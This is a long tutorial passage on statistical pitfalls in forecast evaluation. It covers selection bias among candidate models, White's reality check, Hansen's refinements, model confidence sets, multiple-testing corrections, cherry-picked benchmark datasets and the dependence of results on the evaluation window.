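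| Independent candidates | Typical best r, 12 months | 24 months | 60 months | Coverage of the winner's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 78% |
| 50 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 28% |

More months reduce the bias but don't improve the coverage, because the interval narrows at the same rate.

Real candidates are rarely independent. They forecast the same months, often from the same data, so their sampling errors tend to be positively correlated. If every pair of errors has a correlation of c, the expected lead of the luckiest candidate shrinks by a factor of √(1 − c). Forecasts that correlate at 0.8 with each other would produce a c of roughly 0.8, and the best of ten would then typically score 0.49 instead of 0.68. Shared error can still raise or lower all ten scores at once.

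The team can still sensibly pick the candidate with the highest score. If some candidates really are better than others, it is a reasonable guess for the best. But expecting it to score 0.68 again next year would be a mistake.

### A search that its authors disclosed

Pearce and colleagues tried 84 definitions of an odour episode, and the best gave a correlation of 0.92 between monthly odour reports and gas. The median correlation was 0.52, and the definition they had fixed before the analysis gave 0.85. They state that the interval of 0.82 to 0.99 does not account for their selection of the best definition.

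These details let a reader correct the estimate. The 0.85 has no selection bias from this search. If the months are independent, its 99% Fisher interval is 0.47 to 0.96, compared with 0.69 to 0.98 for the winning definition, so the search makes the evidence look considerably stronger than it is. Some definitions probably capture odour episodes better than others, so luck does not explain the whole gap between 0.92 and the median of 0.52.

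The 0.92 stayed between 0.91 and 0.94 when any one month was left out, so no single month produced the result. This check can't detect the effect of selection, because the definition was chosen for how well it fit all 15 months.

The same study measured the selection effect for its forecasting system. The researchers chose one of 226 configurations by applying a fixed rule to the first half of the scored days, then confirmed the choice on the rest. As a check, they reapplied the rule every week using only earlier days. Choosing on the scored week itself would have raised the skill score by 0.090 (interval 0.048 to 0.137). For comparison, the system's whole advantage over repeating the last recorded day was 0.145.

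### White's reality check

The econometrician Halbert White compared searches of this kind to a newsletter scam. The sender tells half the recipients that the market will rise and half that it will fall, then keeps writing only to those who got the correct prediction. After several months, a fairly large group may have received only correct forecasts and be willing to pay for more.

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, proposed a test of whether the best model in a search beats a baseline by more than the search alone would produce. It extends the paired bootstrap for two models to the whole field:

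1. For each month and model, subtract the model's squared error from the baseline's. The average over the n months is the model's lead, d̄ₖ for model k.
2. Record the largest lead in the field, V = max(√n × d̄ₖ).
3. Resample the months, in blocks if they are dependent, using the same months for every model. Recalculate each lead as d̄ₖ*.
4. Subtract each model's original lead and record the largest result, V* = max[√n × (d̄ₖ* − d̄ₖ)].
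5. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of V* values that are at least as large as V.

The subtraction in step 4 simulates the case where every model is exactly as good as the baseline, so the largest lead is due to luck alone. Drawing the same months for every model preserves the correlation between models, so near-copies of one model don't count as separate attempts. White also extends the method to scores calculated from several averages, such as out-of-sample R-squared. Correlation is also calculated from several averages.

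His example uses daily returns on the S&P 500 share index. He built every possible regression using exactly three of 29 technical indicators, 3,654 in all, and scored their forecasts on 758 days from 1991 to 1994. The baseline was a constant. The best model's mean squared error was about 1% lower than the baseline's. Its p-value was 0.107 when tested as if it were the only model, which some readers might call borderline, but 0.367 under the reality check.

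Choosing the best of about four independent candidates would have raised the p-value by that much. The 3,654 models shared the same 29 indicators, so they offered far fewer separate chances of a lucky result than their number suggests. Multiplying the p-value by the number of models, a common correction, would have been far too severe.

The test accounts only for the candidates entered into it, so a team that discards 40 poor versions and enters the best ten will get a p-value that is too low. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the number of models tried is often unknown in modern machine learning, because each result influences what the researcher tries next. White's procedure makes record-keeping fairly easy, since the team can add a model at any time if it has saved V, the V* values, and the list of resampled months.

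### Poor models and Hansen's refinement

Including poor models in the comparison reduces the power of the reality check. Hansen (2003), in *Asymptotic Tests of Composite Hypotheses*, attributes this to two features of the test and advises against using it in its original form.

The reality check assumes that every model is as good as the baseline. Suppose one model leads the baseline by two standard errors, for a one-sided p-value of 0.023. Adding nine independent models that are plainly worse raises the p-value to about 0.21, because the test allows for the chance that any of them could have come out best by luck.

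The leads are also not standardized. If one added model has monthly error differences that vary three times as much as the others', chance variation in its lead largely determines the maximum. A steadier model would then need a lead of about 4.9 of its own standard errors to be significant, instead of 1.6.

Hansen's 2005 refinement, the test for superior predictive ability, addresses both problems. It divides each lead by its standard error before taking the maximum. It also stops treating a model as equal to the baseline if the model's lead is below −√(2 ln ln n) standard errors, which is −1.35 with 12 months. Such a model keeps its poor average in the resamples, so it rarely produces the maximum.

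A more powerful test may also produce more false positives. *On the Size Control of the Hybrid Test for Predictive Ability* (2020) shows that a later variant, meant to combine the strengths of two tests, can reject too often even in large samples. Hansen's version controls the false positive rate in large samples, but not with 12 months of data. If ten independent candidates all equal the baseline and the error differences are normally distributed, it would falsely identify a winner roughly 15% of the time instead of 5%. This is because the bootstrap does not account for the uncertainty in estimating each standard error from only 12 values, a problem it shares with the percentile interval for a single mean.

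### Keeping a set of models

Both tests need a baseline, and neither says which of the other candidates are also good. The model confidence set, introduced by Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2009) in *The Model Confidence Set*, needs no baseline and usually returns several models:

1. Start with every candidate and test whether they all have the same expected error. The test statistic can be the largest standardized gap between one model's average error and the average of the field, with a bootstrap that resamples the months for all models together.
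2. If the test finds no significant difference, stop and keep all the remaining models.
3. Otherwise remove the model with the largest gap and return to step 1.

In large samples, a 95% set contains the best model at least 95% of the time. It can also contain poor models whose errors vary too much for the test to reject them. As *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) notes, uninformative data leave many models in the set and informative data leave only a few. With 12 months of data, the set may well include every model, which is useful to know if the team was about to discard nine of them. For two models, the procedure reduces to a paired test of equal accuracy, so the inflation team's A and B would both stay in the set.

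### Corrections for the number of tests

Simpler corrections apply stricter thresholds to the p-values. Bonferroni's method divides the significance level by the number of tests, so ten candidates at the 5% level each need a p-value below 0.005. The chance of even one false positive is then at most 5%, whatever the correlation between the candidates. Holm's method gives the same guarantee with slightly more power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method gives a weaker guarantee, that on average no more than 5% of the results it declares significant are false positives. It is better suited to finding promising models than to choosing a single winner.

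With 12 months and ten candidates, a Bonferroni correction raises the correlation needed for the interval to exclude zero from 0.57 to 0.73. The best candidate's typical correlation of 0.68 falls short, with a corrected interval of −0.11 to 0.94. The correction widens the interval to account for choosing the best of ten, but it doesn't lower the estimate of 0.68, which is still too high.

For the 84 odour definitions over 15 months, the threshold is about 0.76 if the months are independent, and 0.92 is well above it. Selection therefore gives little reason to doubt that reports and gas are related, but it does affect the estimate of how strong the relation is.

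For squared errors over a dozen months, paired t-tests with a Bonferroni correction are safer than a bootstrap of the maximum. The best of ten models must then beat the baseline by 3.1 standard errors, compared with 1.8 for a single model chosen in advance. The test is conservative when the candidates are similar, but it accounts for the small sample if the monthly differences are roughly normal and independent.

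### What the correction costs

The table assumes that one model truly beats the baseline, by a margin that a one-sided 5% test would detect 80% of the time if the team tested only that model. It adds independent candidates that equal the baseline. The figures are large-sample calculations.

| Candidates tested | Lead needed, in standard errors | Chance of detecting the real lead | Data needed to restore 80% |
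|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 80% | 1 × |
| 10 | 2.6 | 47% | 1.9 × |
| 50 | 3.1 | 28% | 2.5 × |
| 100 | 3.3 | 21% | 2.8 × |

With 12 months, the starting case already requires an average lead of 0.72 standard deviations of the monthly differences, which is very large for two competent forecasts. Most useful improvements are smaller, so they are less likely to be detected than the table shows. The simplest way to preserve statistical power is to compare only a few candidates, chosen for good reasons.

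A fresh test set makes the correction unnecessary. The team picks its winner on one set of months and scores that model alone on another. If nobody used the new months in choosing, the new score has no selection bias and an ordinary interval applies. But a small fresh set can easily miss skill that exists. In the ten-candidate example, the winner's true correlation is 0.30, and a one-sided 5% test on 12 fresh months would find it to be above zero only 24% of the time. Testing all ten on the original months with a correction would succeed about 40% of the time, because any of the ten can pass.

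A test set is unseen only the first time it is used. If the winning model disappoints and the team tries the runner-up on the same months, it is now using the test set to choose a model. Pearce and colleagues had no unseen period, so they repeated the selection each week using data from earlier days. This approach uses the existing data more fully and scores the whole procedure of choosing a model and forecasting with it, which is what a user would experience. It does not correct for any choices the researchers made after looking at the full record, such as which kinds of model to consider.

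### Choosing the data sets

A researcher with only one model can still select favorable results by choosing which data sets to test it on. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much this can improve a model's ranking. They ran 13 forecasting models, from simple seasonal rules to neural networks, on common benchmark data sets (13 according to the text, 14 in the table). For each model, they then looked for the subset of a given size on which it ranked highest.

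| Data sets reported | Models that can be made to rank first | Models that can reach the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | not stated | 77% |

Papers introducing new models typically use three to six data sets. A researcher who selected four could present any of six of the 13 models as the best. Two of the neural networks, Informer and TCN, ranked from 1st to 13th on individual data sets, yet a favourable selection could put Informer first overall on up to five data sets and TCN on up to six. ETS, a classical technique that tracks level, trend and season, gave the most consistently good results. Roque and colleagues estimate that using six data sets instead of three reduces by about 40% the risk of naming the wrong model as best.

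These percentages describe the most favourable of the 1,001 ways to choose four data sets from 14. They don't show how often researchers choose that way. Researchers who aren't trying to favour a model can still get a misleading winner, though less often.

Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018), in *The UCR Time Series Archive*, give an extreme example from time-series classification. They changed a standard method in a deliberately useless way, by discarding the first quarter of every series. The change reduced the error on all 20 of the data sets they selected. Across all 85 data sets in the archive, it reduced the error by at least one percentage point on only 19, all of which were among the selected 20. A paired test on the 20 would have been overwhelmingly significant, and resampling them would not correct for the selection, because the resamples could not include the data sets left out.

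### Intervals over a fixed list of tasks

The obvious defence is to make everyone use the same long list of tasks. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) has 100 forecasting tasks drawn from 96 data sets in areas such as energy, retail and health. It compares each pair of models by win rate and skill score. The win rate is the share of tasks on which the first model has the smaller error, with ties counting as half. The skill score is one minus the geometric mean, across tasks, of the first model's error divided by the second's, so halving the error on one task and doubling it on another cancel out.

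The intervals come from a paired bootstrap with 1,000 resamples of the tasks. The table gives the three leading models' averages for probability forecasts. The win rate here is measured against all other models, and the skill score against a forecast that repeats the last value from the same season.

| Model | Average win rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 91.4% | 47.3% |
| TiRex | 83.3% | 42.6% |
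| TimesFM-2.5 | 79.6% | 42.2% |

The pairwise intervals show Chronos-2 clearly ahead of every other model but do not separate TiRex from TimesFM-2.5. TimesFM-2.5 has a slightly higher skill score than TiRex for single-value forecasts, which is another reason not to rank the two. The order of the models hardly changes when every subject area gets equal weight.

The researchers do not describe a correction for the number of comparisons. This matters little for first place, because they require the leader to beat every rival separately. It matters more for someone who scans all 210 pairs of the 21 models for any significant difference. If all the models were equally good, we would still expect about ten pairs to look different at the 5% level.

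The intervals also can't show whether developers tuned their models to a public list of tasks. Several of the benchmark's authors helped develop Chronos-2. Shchur and colleagues ask developers to declare any overlap between their training data and the tasks, and replace the affected scores with those of an older model. They acknowledge that hidden test data or forecasts submitted before the outcomes exist would solve this problem, but the second option means waiting months for results.

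### A ranking at the noise level

Adding more tasks helps little when the tasks share most of the chance variation in their results. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin, 2026) compares six pretrained models with five neural networks trained separately for each share. The models forecast the daily returns of five large American companies over ten windows of 20 trading days. With two definitions of returns for each company, there were ten tasks, and pretrained models did best on eight of them. The best average ranks were 2.9 for Moirai-2.0, 3.1 for TimesFM-2.5 and 3.4 for Chronos.

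The researchers warn that the margin of error for the difference between two leading models is about as large as the difference itself. They write that many of the gaps in rank "sit at the noise floor of the test window", which is about 200 days long. The evidence for pretrained models as a group is also weaker than eight wins out of ten suggests, because the two definitions of a daily return give almost the same numbers. The result therefore amounts to wins for four companies out of five. Six of the 11 models were pretrained, so if all 11 were equally good and the companies independent, pretrained models would win for at least four of the five companies about 25% of the time.

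Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin also tested selected models against a forecast of zero return. Two of the ten tests they report were significant, Chronos for Amazon and Moirai-2.0 for Google, each with a p-value of 0.042. They describe these p-values as uncorrected and the results as exploratory. Neither result meets the Bonferroni threshold for ten tests, which is 0.005. Correcting for ten tests is also not enough, because each of the two models was tested after beating ten others on a task for that company. A reality check for each company, with all 11 models included and zero return as the baseline, would account for that earlier selection.

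## Checking whether the evaluation window favours a model

A bootstrap can only resample data from the evaluation window. If the inflation team's 12 months were calm, the interval shows only how the models might score in other calm years. The team has to check separately whether another window would have led to a different result.

A window can make a model look good for several reasons. The outcomes may have varied more than usual, which raises correlation and R-squared even if the forecasts are no more accurate. The mix of calm and turbulent months may have suited one model. Or someone may have picked the start or end date after seeing the scores.

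### More variable outcomes raise the score

Suppose every outcome equals the forecast plus an unpredictable error with variance 1. If the forecasts have variance v, the outcomes have variance v + 1, so R-squared against the average outcome is v/(v + 1) and the correlation is its square root. The table compares two windows of 24 independent months.

| | Volatile window | Calm window |
|---|---|---|
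| Variance of the forecasts | 4 | 0.25 |
| Variance of the outcomes | 5 | 1.25 |
| Mean squared error | 1 | 1 |
| R-squared | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Correlation | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 95% Fisher interval | 0.77 to 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.72 |

The model is equally accurate in both windows, yet the intervals for its correlation don't overlap. Each interval is correct for months like those in its own window, so correlations from papers that used different periods are not comparable, however carefully the intervals were computed.

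Variance can also change which of two models wins when both are evaluated on the same window. Suppose model A uses an imperfectly measured predictor, which adds noise with a variance of 0.5 to its forecasts, and model B always forecasts the average. A's mean squared error is 1.5 in both windows, while B's is 5 in the volatile window and 1.25 in the calm one. A therefore wins in the volatile window and loses in the calm one, even though the relation between the predictor and inflation is the same in both.

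Rossi (2019), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, gives several such cases. In one, a model with a constant, known coefficient forecasts better than a constant forecast, by a margin that rises and falls with the variance of the predictor. In another, the coefficient changes over time, but a change in the error variance offsets this, so accuracy stays the same. She concludes that anyone interested in forecasting should examine the forecast errors over time instead of testing whether the coefficients have changed.

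A simple precaution is to report the mean squared error and the variance of the outcomes over a much longer period alongside R-squared. With a mean squared error of 1 and a long-run variance of 3, either window implies an R-squared of 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 for ordinary times. This conversion assumes that forecast errors don't grow when outcomes become more volatile. Inflation surprises usually grow in turbulent periods, so the figure is only a rough guide.

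### Calm months and crises

Suppose model A's squared error is 0.2 lower than B's in a calm month and 1.0 higher in a crisis month. With one crisis month in 12, A leads by an average of 0.10. With two, the models tie, and with three, B leads by 0.10. If the window contains no crisis months, A leads in every resample.

When a longer history of the outcome is available, the team can weight calm and turbulent months by how often they usually occur. If A leads by 0.2 in calm months, B leads by 1.0 in turbulent ones, and a quarter of all months are turbulent, the weighted difference is 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 1.0 = −0.10, in B's favour. But this requires an estimate of how the models compare in turbulent months, which is very poor if the window has only two of them and impossible if it has none.

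Rossi's survey cites research finding that the predictors that would have helped during the recession of 2007 to 2009 differed from those that work in normal times. *Comparing Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, by Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan, proposes a formal test of whether the difference in forecast performance between two models depends on the state of the economy. The researcher chooses the variable that defines the state, and the test allows for an unknown threshold at which the state changes. This is safer than trying several definitions of "crisis" and keeping the one that separates the models best, but it needs enough months on both sides of the threshold.

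Averages can hide large errors as well as changes in rank. Rossi examines forecasts of US inflation by the Federal Reserve and by a panel of professional forecasters. Both were too low in the 1970s, when oil prices repeatedly rose, and too high for long stretches after 1980. The standard test regresses the forecast errors on the forecasts and tests the hypothesis that the intercept and slope are both zero. It gave p-values of 0.81 and 0.80, so it found no evidence against the hypothesis, because the early and late errors cancelled. When she repeated the test in rolling windows, using a critical value adjusted for the repeated testing, she rejected it for both sets of forecasts.

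### Estimation windows and evaluation windows

A fitted model has two windows. The estimation window supplies the data for its coefficients, and the evaluation window supplies the outcomes for scoring its forecasts. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, describe three ways to combine them:

- Fixed: estimate the coefficients once, before the first forecast.
- Rolling: re-estimate before every forecast, always on the same number of recent months.
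- Recursive, also called expanding: re-estimate before every forecast on all the data so far.

With a fixed amount of data, starting the evaluation later leaves more months for estimation, which makes the forecasts better, but fewer for judging them. Moving the start therefore changes both the model being scored and the months used to score it. Clark and McCracken found little guidance in the literature on where to divide the sample. A team scoring finished forecasts, such as those of an expert panel, only has to choose the evaluation window.

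A researcher who chooses a model's settings by comparing their results needs a third period of data, separate from the training and test periods. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) uses the forecasts for February 1980 to December 1999 to choose the design of its one-month-ahead model, and keeps the later period, through December 2024, for testing. It assigns each forecast to a period by the date of the outcome, not the date of the forecast. Without that rule, a 12-month-ahead forecast made in the last months of the first period would be scored on an outcome from the test period.

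### Choosing the dates after seeing the scores

Suppose A and B are equally accurate and their monthly differences in squared error are independent. The team tests the difference over the last 12, 24, 36, 48 and 60 months, and reports whichever window gives the clearest result. At least one of the five tests will be significant at the 5% level about 14% of the time. Testing five separate years would raise this to 23%, because results from windows that don't overlap are independent. Extending a window year by year until one model is significantly ahead creates the same problem, except that the end date varies instead of the start date.

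Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, studied the problem for nested regressions, where the larger model is a benchmark plus extra predictors. They re-estimate both models recursively. A fraction ρ of the sample goes to the first estimate and the rest to evaluation. Their statistic is the total reduction in squared error from the extra predictors, divided by the variance of the errors. If there is one extra predictor and it is useless, the statistic behaves in large samples like

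√(1 − ρ) × (Z₁² − Z₂²) + ln ρ

where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. This assumes errors of constant variance. The part in brackets averages zero, so the statistic averages ln ρ. This penalty for estimation error is −2.3 when the first estimate uses 10% of the data and −0.1 when it uses 90%. Each split has its own critical value, and the test is correct for a split chosen in advance.

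The table shows how often a useless set of predictors appears helpful in the test if the researcher tries every split between 10% and 90% of the sample and keeps the best result.

| Intended rate of false positives | One extra predictor | Five extra predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 15% | 22% |
| 10% | 25% | 38% |

Late splits raise the false-positive rate the most. Searching only between 80% and 90% of the sample is enough to double it from 5%. A useless predictor is most likely to produce its smallest p-value in that range, where the evaluation window is short, while a useful one tends to produce it at an early split.

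Short evaluation windows also make real skill harder to detect. The part of the statistic that reflects a true effect is proportional to √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the fraction of the sample before the split. This factor is 0.95 for a split at 10% of the sample and 0.32 for a split at 90%. Hansen and Timmermann therefore recommend an early split, which leaves a long evaluation window.

The paper also calculates that, after a search over all splits between 10% and 90%, the smallest p-value must be below 1.3% with one extra predictor, or below 1.1% with two, for a true 5% test. For three or more, it gives a threshold below 0.1%, but its own rejection rates imply about 1%.

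Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, address the choice of estimation window length. Trying several lengths and reporting the best will produce false findings, but a researcher who tries only one may miss real predictive ability. Their tests calculate the statistic for a wide range of lengths and use either its largest value or its average, with corresponding critical values. Hansen and Timmermann object that statistics from different splits have different scales, so some splits would dominate the maximum. They instead combine p-values, which are on the same scale at every split.

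Diebold, who co-developed the Diebold–Mariano test, concluded from Hansen and Timmermann's results that a test on the full sample would be better, because holding back data for evaluation reduces power and brings no benefit in the settings Hansen and Timmermann study. His conclusion follows if the researcher chose both regressions before seeing the data and the relation is stable. It is less persuasive for a model found through a long search, and it offers no alternative for scoring forecasts from experts or a language model, where there is no regression to test.

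Even with an honest split, a test on the later part of a sample estimates the average difference between the models for that part, which may not equal the average for the whole period if their relative accuracy changes over time (*Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters*, 2025).

### Predicting the return on shares

The best-known dispute about evaluation windows concerns the equity premium, which is the return on shares minus the return on a safe investment. Economists have proposed many predictors of it, including dividends, interest rates and the gap between the yields of risky and safe corporate bonds. In 2008 Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch tested these predictors against the historical mean. According to Rossi's summary, they found that most models that had predicted well in the past, especially around the oil shock of the early 1970s, had since done poorly against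 the mean. The out-of-sample R-squared of such a predictor can be positive over a window that includes the oil shock and negative over a later one. Goyal, Welch and Athanasse Zafirov later added predictors from newer papers and more recent years of data, and many of the newer predictors also failed.

Hansen and Timmermann show how much results depend on when the evaluation window starts. They used 1,020 months of US share returns, from 1926 to 2010. Their evaluation windows started between July 1934 and May 2002, and all ended in December 2010. Their first predictor was the default spread, the yield on medium-grade corporate bonds minus the yield on the safest ones.

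The default spread's p-values were consistently below 5% to 10% for start dates between the early 1950s and the early 1970s, but it gave no significant improvement for earlier or later starts. A researcher would therefore have reported that it predicts returns if they started in 1960 but not if they started in 1980. The smallest p-value was 3.4%, which rises above 10% after correcting for the choice of split.

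The dividend yield did better, with a smallest p-value below 0.001, which remains significant after the correction. The evidence was strong for windows starting in the mid-1930s and for those starting in the late 1990s or later. A finding can therefore remain significant after correcting for the choice of dates, but this correction doesn't account for how many other predictors economists had tried.

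Hansen and Timmermann's other example resembles the inflation team's problem. The benchmark predicted monthly US inflation from the previous two months' values, and the larger model added four summary measures drawn from 131 economic series. The p-value was close to 1 when the evaluation started in mid-1973. It fell below 0.10 for starts between 1980 and 1982, after the Federal Reserve changed its policy. It later reached a minimum of about 0.02, which is not significant at the 5% level after the correction.

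A predictor may stop working for at least two reasons. The relation may have been real and then faded, perhaps because investors learned of it and traded on it. Rossi cites a study in which the profits of some trading rules disappeared soon after the rules were published. Or the relation may never have existed, and appeared only because researchers tried many predictors. Scores from the original window can't show which explanation is right, and under either one, an R-squared from the 1970s is a poor guide to how well the predictor will do in the next decade.

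### The fluctuation test

Splitting a sample at one date can miss a change that happened elsewhere. Giacomini and Rossi, in *Forecast Comparisons in Unstable Environments*, proposed a test in 2010 that follows the difference between two models through the whole evaluation window:

1. Start from the n monthly differences dₜ of the Diebold–Mariano test (B's squared error minus A's).
2. Choose the length m of a rolling window, as a share of n, before looking at the results.
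3. Estimate the standard deviation σ of the differences from all n months, with an allowance for dependence between neighbouring months.
4. For every run of m consecutive months, calculate F = √m × (average of dₜ in the run) / σ.
5. Plot F against time. If it goes beyond the critical value at any point, reject the hypothesis that the models were equally accurate throughout.

The critical value has to allow for the number of overlapping runs. For a two-sided 5% test, it is about 2.8 when m is half of n. If no difference exists, someone who used the usual 1.96 would still find one about 30% of the time. Shorter runs need a higher critical value. Fabian Krueger provides an R function, `fluctuation_test`, that takes the two series of errors, draws the plot and returns the critical values for runs of 10% to 90% of the evaluation window.

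Suppose the team had 60 months of forecasts, and A was better in the first 30 by half a standard deviation of the monthly differences, while B was better by the same amount in the last 30. The ordinary Diebold–Mariano test on all 60 months would usually find no significant difference. With runs of 30 months, F would be about 2.4 at the start and −2.4 at the end, plus or minus chance variation. It would go above 2.8 or below −2.8 only slightly more than half the time, so a complete reversal of a fairly large lead could go undetected with five years of data.

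The reversal contributes to the problem by inflating σ, from 1 to about 1.12 in this example. Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, suggest applying standard tests for a change in the mean to the series dₜ instead. Giacomini and Rossi also offer a test for a single lasting reversal, which suits cases where one event, such as a change in monetary policy, might have changed the ranking.

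None of these tests is useful with 12 months of data. A six-month run is too short for the large-sample critical values, and a very short run makes the false-positive rate unreliable in any sample.

### How well rankings carry over

Three studies from 2026 measure how much scores or rankings change between periods. All three use far more data than the inflation team has, so most of what they find is not just small-sample noise.

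In *A Three-Variable Benchmark for Post-GFC Covered Interest Parity Deviations*, Shin (2026) predicts the difference between the yield on a US government bond and the yield on a foreign one after hedging the currency risk. The model uses three public indicators and covers 11 currencies at several maturities. Starting with three years of data, Shin re-estimated the model before each new year and used it to predict that year. Over 2011 to 2025, the pooled out-of-sample R-squared was 0.503, measured against the estimation-period average for the same currency and maturity. The table shows five of the 15 years.

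| Year | Pooled R-squared | Median across currencies and maturities |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.632 | 0.472 |
| 2015 | 0.146 | −0.894 |
| 2016 | 0.720 | 0.225 |
| 2017 | 0.414 | −0.119 |
| 2018 | 0.239 | 0.079 |

The highest and lowest of the 15 yearly scores came in consecutive years, each with more than 24,000 observations. In 2015 the pooled score was positive, but the forecasts were much worse than the baseline for more than half of the currency and maturity combinations. The pooled score gives most weight to the combinations with the largest movements.

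The yearly scores also give a better interval than the 345,220 daily observations would. The scores average 0.495, with a standard deviation of 0.18. If the years are independent, the 95% interval for the long-run average is about 0.40 to 0.59. Someone who plans to use the model next year needs the range for a single new year, which is much wider, at about 0.10 to 0.89.

Shin also left out one year at a time and estimated the model on all the others, including later ones. The pooled R-squared was almost unchanged at 0.499, but the average of the yearly scores fell to 0.347, and the scores for 2014, 2017 and 2018 were not positive. 2014 went from one of the better years to one of the worst even though its evaluation window was the same. The new estimation window had changed both the coefficients and the average used as the baseline. A likely reason is that the average for 2008 to 2013, which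 includes the financial crisis, was an easy baseline to beat in 2014.

Choudhry, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *A Verifier from the Past*, tested whether past rankings predict future ones. They gave a pretrained forecasting model, Chronos-2, many altered versions of the same history, such as one with the oldest part removed or one with changes in place of levels. They ranked these versions by how well their forecasts would have done at earlier dates, then compared that ranking with the results on new data. They used GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with 97 combinations of data and forecast horizon.

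The median Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.63 when the researchers averaged the new results over all the windows in a combination, and 0.25 for individual windows. The version with the best past record was also the best in the new data for 19% of combinations and about 11% of individual windows. These are all versions of one model, and rival models that differ more might be easier to rank.

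The results of a single window are noisy, so its ranking would agree less with any earlier ranking even if nothing had changed. The fall from 0.63 to 0.25 therefore doesn't prove that the best version keeps changing. Noise also explains part of the large gain from picking each window's best version in hindsight (17% to 19%, compared with 0.4% to 1.3% for the proposed method), because the best of many noisy results is usually partly lucky. Whatever the cause, the ranking from one short window is a weak guide to the next, so the distinction matters little to a team that has only one.

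Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, scored 19 open language models on 12 sets of dated questions and tasks to see whether the models' ranks changed over time. The clearest case was a task of sorting scientific papers into 172 subject categories by title. In each of the 11 years tested, Llama-3.1-70B had the highest average score over all earlier years, but Qwen3-32B with reasoning turned on was the best model in 10 of those years. The data set has about two million papers, so sampling error can't explain the reversal. The researchers call it the most severe failure in their analysis of choosing a model by its past average.

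Across all tasks, the previous year's score predicted a model's next score with an average error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.1 points for the average of all earlier years. With monthly data, the latest score was again a more accurate predictor than the long-run average, but it was worse for selecting the best model. Most of the gain in accuracy came from months that were easier or harder for every model, which doesn't affect how the models rank.

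Hansen and Timmermann's advice to use a long evaluation window, which these results seem to contradict, comes from calculations that assume the predictor's effect is constant. In that case, older data are as good as new. Thomas and colleagues had thousands of examples for most years and could discard the old ones, but a team with 24 monthly forecasts would raise the standard error by about 40% if it kept only the latest 12. It is better to keep the whole window and look for a change within it. Dropping the earlier months because the ranking seems to have changed would mean choosing the start date after seeing the scores.

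### The checks in order

The checks below go from planning to reporting. Most take little computing time, but some use up months of data when the sample is already small.

1. **Fix the window in advance.** Write down the first and last month to be scored, the horizon and the rule for re-estimating the models. This uses no data. It does mean accepting the result if the window turns out to be unusually calm, though the team can still describe how unusual it was.

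2. **Use rolling origins.** A single holdout, as *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019) describes it, fits the model on the first part of the series and tests it on the last. With rolling origins, the team forecasts from many successive dates, each time with only the data available then, so the result depends less on one starting point. This is expensive in a short series. With 36 months of data, of which the first estimate needs 24, there are 12 one-month-ahead forecasts but only seven at a horizon of six months, and those seven overlap heavily. Past origins are also no use for a language model that may have memorized the outcomes.

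3. **Plot the score by period.** Yearly values of R-squared are informative when each year has many observations, as in the currency study. A correlation from three months is meaningless. For a short series, plot the running total of dₜ. It rises while A is ahead and falls while B is ahead, and the difference between its heights at two dates is A's total lead between them, so a reader can check every possible window on one chart. Next to the chart, give the variance of the outcomes and the share of turbulent months, with the same figures for a longer history.

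4. **Drop each period in turn.** Suppose B's squared errors minus A's add up to 2.0, −0.4, −0.3 and −0.3 in the four quarters of the year. A leads by 1.0 in total, but without the first quarter B leads by 1.0. The check takes a minute and needs no extra data. It can reveal that a lead depends on one quarter, but a lead that survives may still depend on a condition that all four quarters shared.

5. **Report every window tried.** Give the score for each one, including those that favoured the other model. If the team wants a significance test as well, the threshold must rise. For the five nested windows of 12 to 60 months, every test needs a statistic above 2.41 instead of 1.96, or a p-value below about 0.016. Keeping the same power then takes up to 35% more data, which is a good reason to choose one window at the start.

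The inflation team can do most of this with its 12 months of data, but it can't run a fluctuation test or estimate how A and B compare in a recession. Without using the forecasts, it can check how much inflation varied in those months compared with the previous 20 years.
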